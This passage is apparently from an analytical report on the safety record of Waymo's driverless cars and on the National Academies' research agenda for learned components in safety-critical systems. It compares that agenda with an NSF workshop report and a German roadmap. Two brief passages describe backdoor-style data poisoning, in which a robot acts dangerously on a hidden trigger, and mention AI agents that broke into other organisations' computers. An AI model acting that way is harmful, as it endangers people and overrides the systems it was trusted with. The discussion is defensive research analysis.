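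Teoh and colleagues provide an independent check in a preprint that had not passed peer review by July 2026. Over about 50 million miles, they counted 64 driverless Waymo crashes that a person might have reported to the police. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 per cent. Allowing for chance in a count of 64, the interval for that reduction is about 60 to 76 per cent. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. It was 4 per cent higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven much less.

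The researchers read the companies' crash descriptions and judged which crashes a person would have reported. These judgments are subjective, but only large errors would reverse the result. At the human rate, Waymo would have had 203 such crashes, so the researchers would have had to wrongly dismiss about 139 serious crashes as trivial.

Company descriptions of crashes can be misleading. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model classify crashes from these descriptions and compared the results with separate data on where the vehicles touched. The contact data showed that the automated car ran into the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Jang therefore used the contact data to study rear-end collisions. In the more serious ones, automated cars hit the vehicle ahead about an eighth as often as they were hit from behind. For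 human drivers, the two are equally common.

Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often per mile than human-driven cars. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that automated cars are hit mainly because they brake abruptly.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that empty cars make the injury figures look better, because fewer people are there to be hurt in a crash. In Jang's data, about half the driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the more serious crashes, 28 per cent of the driverless ones injured someone, rising to 44 per cent when the automated car had people in it. IIHS reports that Waymo had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Multiplying Waymo's injury rate by 44 ÷ 28 to adjust for empty cars would still leave a reduction of about 70 per cent.

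Insurance claims show a similar pattern and don't depend on whether anyone called the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re that covered 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, it had 86 per cent fewer property damage claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims.

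The evidence for automated cars in general is more mixed. Jang describes a 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding that matched 2,100 accidents involving automation with 35,113 involving human drivers. Automated vehicles did better in most conditions, but their odds of an accident were about five times higher at dawn or dusk and twice as high when turning. The study included cars with driver assistance, so it may have little bearing on Waymo, but an average can hide a weakness like the one at dawn or dusk.

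### Can Waymo claim to save lives yet?

The mileage is still too low for a firm claim about deaths. At the 2024 US rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, 220 million miles would result in between two and three deaths. At least two people have died in crashes involving driverless Waymos. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe hit the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then hit him.

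With two deaths, Waymo would need about 525 million miles to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is below the national rate. According to EVwire, Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it might reach that total in the second half of 2027 if nobody else died. If Waymo excludes both deaths on the reasonable ground that other people caused the crashes, it also has to exclude human drivers who were hit through no fault of their own, which lowers the human rate as well.

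The national figure isn't closely comparable with Waymo's record either, because it includes motorways and country roads. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Waymo's driverless cars didn't use interstates or freeways during the IIHS study, although such roads account for 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Waymo began carrying the public on freeways in November 2025, so most of its published record comes from a narrower range of roads than it now serves.

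### School buses, gates and a power cut

A car can do something dangerous many times without hitting anyone. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a video showed a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Austin's school district then reported 19 cases of Waymos illegally passing its buses, at least five of them after the company updated its software. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December. More violations followed, and in January 2026 the NTSB began its own investigation.

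None of these cases would count in a comparison of crash rates. They also show how difficult the National Academies' "outer loop" can be. Waymo knew which situation its cars handled badly and had recordings of it, but its first correction didn't solve the problem.

Other failures involved objects that people usually notice. In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 vehicles after collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. In January 2026, one of its cars hit a nine-year-old child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the child ran out from behind a parked vehicle and the car braked from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before impact. If so, the car reacted quickly, but investigators still have to consider whether 17 mph was too fast near a school.

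*Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026) describes how Waymos stopped in the streets with their hazard lights on when a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025. The company's remote staff, who help cars in unclear situations, appear to have received more requests than they could handle. Stopping is a safe response for one car in an unclear situation, but because the whole fleet shares this fallback, many cars can stop at once and block ambulances, which is a common-cause failure.

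### Aircraft and power grids

The National Academies mainly discuss what machine learning could do for infrastructure. In their table of benefits, for example, they suggest that it could help power companies anticipate demand. They don't describe any learned component in use on a grid, or any failure of one.

Power companies have used neural networks to forecast demand since the 1990s. The forecasts help operators decide which power stations to run, and operators already allow for errors. If demand is 50 gigawatts and the forecast is 2 per cent too low, they are one gigawatt short and call on reserve plants. The arrangement is most vulnerable to events such as a record cold spell, which can simultaneously raise demand, disable gas plants and fall outside the forecast's training data. The protection equipment that disconnects faulty lines generally follows fixed rules.

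Learned software has directly controlled some industrial equipment. In 2018, Google described a neural network that adjusted the cooling in its data centres every five minutes, and reported average energy savings of about 30 per cent. A local control system checked each instruction against limits set by the operators, who could return to conventional control at any time. This arrangement is close to the simplex architecture, though a mistake in data-centre cooling is more likely to damage computers than injure people.

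Airlines mostly use machine learning on the ground. Since 2021, for instance, Alaska Airlines has used software that suggests routes to its dispatchers, who can reject them. Learned controllers have flown real aircraft in research. In 2023, DARPA and the US Air Force tested them in mock combat, with the controllers flying a modified F-16 against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The modified aircraft carried safety pilots, who never had to take over during the dogfights, according to DARPA.

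With so few learned components in control, a clean accident record would be weak evidence that they are safe, and it would be hard to verify. US power companies must report major disturbances, but the federal form has no category for learned software. Pilots can report near misses confidentially to NASA, but a pilot who gets a bad route may not know that a neural network suggested it. The public therefore has no failure rate for learned components in either industry, even for those that only give advice.

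### How safe are systems with imperfect parts?

Waymo's figures allow a rough comparison with the National Academies' benchmark of 10⁻⁹. Assuming an average speed of 15 mph, three serious crashes in 220 million miles give:

3 ÷ 220,000,000 × 15 ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

The human rate on the same basis is about 3 × 10⁻⁶. Waymo's rate is about a sixteenth of that but still 200 times the benchmark. The comparison with the benchmark is a little unfair to Waymo, because its total includes crashes that other drivers caused, while 10⁻⁹ normally applies to a single kind of failure. Even so, a system built from learned parts can evidently be much safer than a human driver and still fall far short of the level the committee uses to judge those parts.

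This supports the committee's advice to design the whole system around unreliable components, but the crash data can't show which parts of the design are responsible for the results. Waymo combines cameras, radar and lidar, chooses where its cars operate, and has remote staff who can help. It doesn't publish how often a detector misses a person or how often another sensor corrects the error. A very good detector with weak safeguards could produce the same crash rate as a mediocre one with strong safeguards, but the two systems might perform very differently in a new city.

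## How complete is the research agenda, and who is pursuing it?

The National Academies' ten research gaps cover most of the technical problems with learned components, but include little about the people who supervise a system, the attackers who might target it, or how guarantees about separate parts combine. Two other research agendas, one American and one German, together cover all of these subjects. The Academies also don't say which gap matters most, what closing it would cost, or who should do the work. Researchers had begun work on many of the gaps before the report came out, so that work is not evidence of the report's influence.

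### The ten gaps

The Academies number the gaps but don't rank them. They set no budgets or deadlines and assign no gap to an agency. As their task required, they make no formal recommendations. They rarely say what would close a gap, so most entries in the third column are inferences from their discussion.

| Gap | Need | What would count as success | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tools for specifying and collecting data | Data that cover every specified condition of use | Nobody can list every way the world will vary |
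| 2 | Benchmark data sets | Public sets for all five kinds of component, with scenarios and estimates of harm | Few exist, and dangerous or novel cases are hard to collect |
| 3 | Learning algorithms and theory for varied scenarios | Risk below the limit for every plausible mix of scenarios | A model made safe for the worst mix may perform poorly |
| 4 | Ways to prevent or detect shortcuts | Every learned relationship has a causal basis | Causal methods may need experiments that engineers can't run |
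| 5 | Explanation and attribution at scale | Engineers can trace errors to their causes without much manual work | Current methods are labour-intensive |
| 6 | A general way to represent uncertainty in complex predictions | One method that works for tumours, traffic and paths | The parts of a prediction depend on one another |
| 7 | A general way to calibrate that uncertainty | Stated uncertainty matches the error rate after release | Conditions after release may differ from the calibration data |
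| 8 | Verification of larger networks, and new approaches | Proofs that cover realistic changes, such as rain | Costs can grow exponentially, and simple pixel changes don't describe rain |
| 9 | Evaluation of whole systems throughout their lives | Tests of reliability, robustness and resilience from development to operation | Small changes to data or software can greatly change behaviour |
| 10 | Metrics and guardrails for specific tasks | Measurements that bear on a particular hazard | Engineers often can't tell why an opaque model scores well or badly |

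Only Gap 3 has something close to a clear success criterion: given a risk limit and a range of scenario mixes, researchers can check whether a component stays below the limit. "Scalable" explanation has no threshold, so a funder couldn't tell when researchers had achieved it. A test for Gap 5 might involve planting hidden artefacts in the training data of 100 networks and asking engineers who don't know what to look for to find at least 90 of them within a day each.

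Some gaps also depend on others. Researchers can't calibrate a representation of uncertainty (Gap 7) until they have chosen one (Gap 6), and they need benchmarks that include scenarios and harms (Gap 2) to compare the algorithms in Gap 3. A funder with money for only a few projects would probably do well to start with data tools and benchmarks, because most of the other work needs them.

### No gap for novelty

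In their summary, the National Academies say researchers should make learned components better at quantifying their uncertainty, letting engineers trace their errors, recognising inputs outside their competence, and staying accurate under known disturbances. Most of these four qualities correspond to at least one numbered gap, but recognising unfamiliar inputs does not, although Gap 2 includes the need for benchmarks to test it. The omission is odd, because the Academies want a novelty detector in every learned component and existing detectors miss many new objects.

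The National Academies instead raise novelty among some unnumbered questions at the end of the research chapter. They ask, for example, whether anyone can estimate how many kinds of object are missing from the training data. Statisticians have part of an answer in the *Good–Turing estimate*, which uses the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once:

chance that the next object is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen once ÷ objects seen

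If engineers sort 10 million recorded road objects by kind and find 1,000 kinds that appear only once, about one object in 10,000 on the same roads should be of a kind they haven't seen. This estimate could help a carmaker decide whether to collect more data, but it doesn't show how many kinds are missing or what they look like. It also assumes that the recordings are random samples of the roads where the car will drive, and that the people sorting them can recognise a new kind.

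### A national effort and new courses

The National Academies propose a national effort on *embodied AI*, meaning AI that exchanges information and energy with the physical world. They model it on the US cyber-physical systems initiative from the start of this century. A presidential advisory committee and a federal programme that coordinates computing research urged the government to act. The National Science Foundation (NSF) and DARPA then ran programmes with agencies responsible for transport, agriculture, health and standards.

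The precedent is relevant because that initiative also had to bring together researchers from separate disciplines. The Academies say it had a profound impact but cite no evaluation of its results. They mention the agencies only as part of this history and don't say which should lead the new effort.

The proposal also has two purposes, making systems more capable and making them safer. The Academies observe that embodied AI has lagged behind AI for language and games, and they want "a fundamentally new level of capabilities" for safety-critical systems. They insist that safety must underlie the work, but they don't reserve any share of it for safety research. A funder could spend nearly all the money on more capable robots and still claim to be following the proposal. Requiring a hazard analysis in each project would make that harder.

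The other institutional proposal concerns training. The National Academies call for graduate courses that combine machine learning, information technology, system safety, security and cooperation between people and machines. They also want computer science departments to teach safety engineering, and employers to retrain people already working in the field. A student working on the braking car might train a pedestrian detector, derive its requirements from a hazard analysis, and defend a safety case before an examiner from industry.

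Courses on safe autonomy and trustworthy AI have begun to appear in the US, and the Academies name several conferences where the two communities meet, including the Conference on Robot Learning. This weakens their claim that the communities hardly interact, though a few conferences don't amount to shared training. The proposed curriculum also includes security and human–machine cooperation, which the committee left out of its study.

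### People who supervise machines

The National Academies say they excluded both subjects because each is large enough to need its own study. That is a fair reason for a small committee not to review decades of human factors research. It is a weaker reason not to list the interaction between a learned component and its supervisor as a research gap, because developers often rely on supervision to make up for the component's errors.

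Suppose the software in a supervised car makes one dangerous mistake in 10,000 hours, and the supervisor catches 90 per cent of these mistakes. Engineers then improve the software tenfold. A supervisor who works 2,000 hours a year now encounters a dangerous mistake once in 50 years instead of once in five, pays less attention, and catches only half of them:

before: 1/10,000 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵ uncaught mistakes per hour

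after: 1/100,000 × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ uncaught mistakes per hour

Making the software ten times better makes the supervised car only twice as safe. The supervisor's figures are invented, but the Tempe crash showed that the danger is real. An evaluation of the software alone would miss how little safety the supervised car gains. Gap 9, which concerns whole systems in use, could cover this, and Gap 2 includes benchmarks on modelling what users believe. Neither gap specifically includes measuring how supervision changes as the software improves.

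### Attackers

Security changes the safety argument because an attacker can choose the conditions. An attacker can try to disable a car's camera and radar at once, even if engineers have shown that the two rarely fail together by chance. The "outer loop" of retraining adds another risk, because a carmaker has to send new software to its cars, and a forged update could reach the whole fleet.

The committee didn't apply its exclusion consistently. In the engineering chapter, it wants developers to include attacks in their scenarios and to test every learned component for robustness against them. These tests concern altered inputs, so they wouldn't reveal a forged update or tampering with the training data. Incidents in 2026 in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers also fall outside the study, because its definition of safety covers only physical harm.

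### What an NSF workshop adds

*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) sets out a broader agenda, which researchers discussed at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025. They distinguished between safety with respect to a system's physical state, its adversaries and the people around it. A robot could stay within its speed limit and resist attacks but still seem unsafe to a patient who can't tell what it will do next. The participants also wanted a model to be considered unsafe if it gives correct answers for the wrong reasons, which would apply to the pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals.

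They agree with the Academies on the need to quantify uncertainty, build benchmarks and verify larger systems. They add the problem of *data poisoning*, in which an attacker alters some of the training data. A poisoned robot might behave normally until it detects a particular signal and then act dangerously. An ordinary test set would be very unlikely to contain that signal, so tools for Gap 1 would need to check where the data came from as well as which conditions the data covers.

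The workshop also gave more attention to runtime assurance, including *shielding*, which blocks actions during training or use that would break a stated safety rule. But participants warned that if engineers allow for too many worst cases, a system can become so cautious that it is less safe. A car that brakes hard for every shadow is an example.

Another problem that the participants raised is how to combine statistical guarantees. Suppose a car has eight learned components, each with a 99 per cent guarantee. Without assuming that their errors are independent, engineers can add up the failure rates:

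chance that all eight are right ≥ 1 − 8 × 1% = 92%

Guaranteeing 99 per cent overall in this way requires each component to fail no more than 0.125 per cent of the time. With conformal prediction, this raises the minimum number of calibration examples for each component from 99 to 799. Each guarantee also has to hold inside the complete car. If engineers calibrated a path predictor on correct pedestrian positions, its guarantee no longer applies when the detector supplies wrong ones. None of the ten gaps explicitly includes this problem, though work on Gap 9 might address it.

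The priorities shared by the workshop and the Academies may well be right, but the two groups didn't reach them independently, so their agreement is weaker support than it may appear. Pappas, who chaired the Academies' committee, took part in the workshop, which his university hosted. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the Academies' study, had also helped fund the NSF programme whose researchers the workshop brought together.

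### What German industry wanted

A German agenda is older and more detailed than the Academies' agenda. SafeTRANS, a research network for transport safety, released its *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications* (2023), a slightly revised version of a proposal that the contributors had sent to the German research ministry in 2021. Werner Damm, who later resigned from the Academies' committee, moderated the work. Companies including Bosch, Siemens and Volkswagen contributed their priorities, and the academic contributors listed 47 research challenges in eight groups.

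The table compares how the three agendas treat some of the main subjects.

| Subject | National Academies | NSF workshop | SafeTRANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Gaps 6 and 7 | Guarantees that depend on assumptions about inputs | Reliable warnings for familiar and unfamiliar inputs at once |
| Verification | Gap 8 | Proofs, statistical checks and runtime monitoring | Proofs about the network together with the machine it controls |
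| People | Mostly excluded | One of three kinds of safety | Explanation, handover and teamwork |
| Attackers | Mostly excluded | One of four working groups | Mainly robustness to altered inputs |
| Safety cases | No separate gap | Certification as an open question | One of eight groups of challenges |

The SafeTRANS roadmap would give researchers specific questions about supervision, such as how a car can determine that its driver understands the situation well enough to take over. It records that some companies considered a safe handover unsolvable with current methods. If a driver needs ten seconds to understand what is happening, a car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) travels 300 metres in that time. The car has to detect the problem that far ahead or handle it alone, and a car that can do that reliably may not need the driver.

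The roadmap also covers learning systems that react to one another. For example, a million home batteries might each learn to charge when electricity was cheapest the night before. If each draws 5 kW, charging at 2 a.m. adds 5 GW to demand and raises the price, so the next night they all move to 3 a.m. The spike in demand could keep moving from hour to hour even though every battery works as intended. Testing one battery wouldn't reveal this problem, and the Academies mention instability only in individual controllers.

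For safety cases, SafeTRANS wants engineers to derive requirements for each learned component from the system's safety target. This is difficult because engineers don't yet know enough about how such components fail. A detector that stops working and reports the fault is much easier to design around than one that confidently reports an empty road when something is there. SafeTRANS therefore asks whether training could control the type of failure as well as the number of failures.

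The German companies also had a simpler remedy for many uses, which was to change the surroundings. On line 1 of the Paris Metro, the construction of the track and stations keeps people and other trains out of an automatic train's way, so its developers don't need a detector that recognises every kind of pedestrian. SafeTRANS acknowledges that such restrictions are expensive to guarantee and don't suit every application, but for a factory robot, a fence may improve safety more than several years of research on novelty detection.

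SafeTRANS points out that researchers have studied many of these properties separately but have hardly begun to guarantee them together. For example, making a detector more robust can make it less accurate. The Academies' list has the same weakness, since progress on one gap could make another harder to close.

### A $1.5 billion bet on rules

Carchidi, writing for the New Lines Institute, favours *neuro-symbolic* AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules or logic. In the braking car, a network might locate people, and a rule might forbid any speed at which the car couldn't stop before reaching the nearest person. Engineers can read and verify the rule, and it covers speeds that never appeared in the training data.

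The executive summary proposes that US agencies invest $1.5 billion over five years in neuro-symbolic research for safety-critical uses. It also proposes an NSF research institute costing $80 million to $100 million over the same period, and NIST working groups on evaluation and on measures of readiness for autonomous operation. These proposals include costs and responsible agencies, which the Academies' agenda lacks.

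The case for spending so much on one family of methods is less clear. The National Academies write that neuro-symbolic models do best in simulated environments and have trouble with new tasks. They attribute this partly to the loose connection between perception and reasoning. As with runtime assurance, a correct rule can't protect a person the network fails to detect.

The NSF workshop and SafeTRANS both see combining learning with symbolic reasoning as promising, but as one direction among many. SafeTRANS is particularly interested in physical laws. If a heavy lorry can't stop in time at 50 km/h, it can't stop in time at 60 either, and a system that includes this rule doesn't need separate examples for every speed. Such knowledge helps most with planning and control. Funders who want to reduce errors in perception would have to support other methods as well.

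### Work that was already under way

NSF had started funding much of this research before the Academies published their agenda. In 2023 and 2024, it joined two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, in issuing calls for a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. According to *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI*, most of the researchers selected for the programme came from control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods, so the workshop's organisers also invited specialists in machine learning theory and language models. The workshop, held eight months before the Academies published their report, was the kind of exchange between disciplines that they call for.

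The workshop's participants argue that governments should pay for such research because companies find it hard to make money from safety. Their argument is plausible for shared benchmarks and verification tools, which a company's competitors could use for free. It is less convincing for a carmaker's own products, since a serious crash can end a programme. Public money would probably achieve most on the shared tools, which account for much of Gaps 1, 2 and 8.

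DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme also began before the report. The National Academies cite it as existing work and credit it with advancing the verification of systems that contain learned components. The yearly verification contest predates the report too, so the progress its entrants made on Gap 8 by 2026 isn't a response to the agenda.

Work published after the report wasn't necessarily prompted by it. NIST's March 2026 review of monitoring addresses part of Gap 9, but a review of that size had probably begun well before October 2025. Carchidi's proposals share the Academies' concern with safety-critical systems, but that doesn't show that the report influenced them. Neither example shows whether the report has led to new funding or changed any agency's plans. Better evidence of influence would be a call for proposals that adopts some of the ten gaps, or a budget request for the national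 effort on embodied AI.
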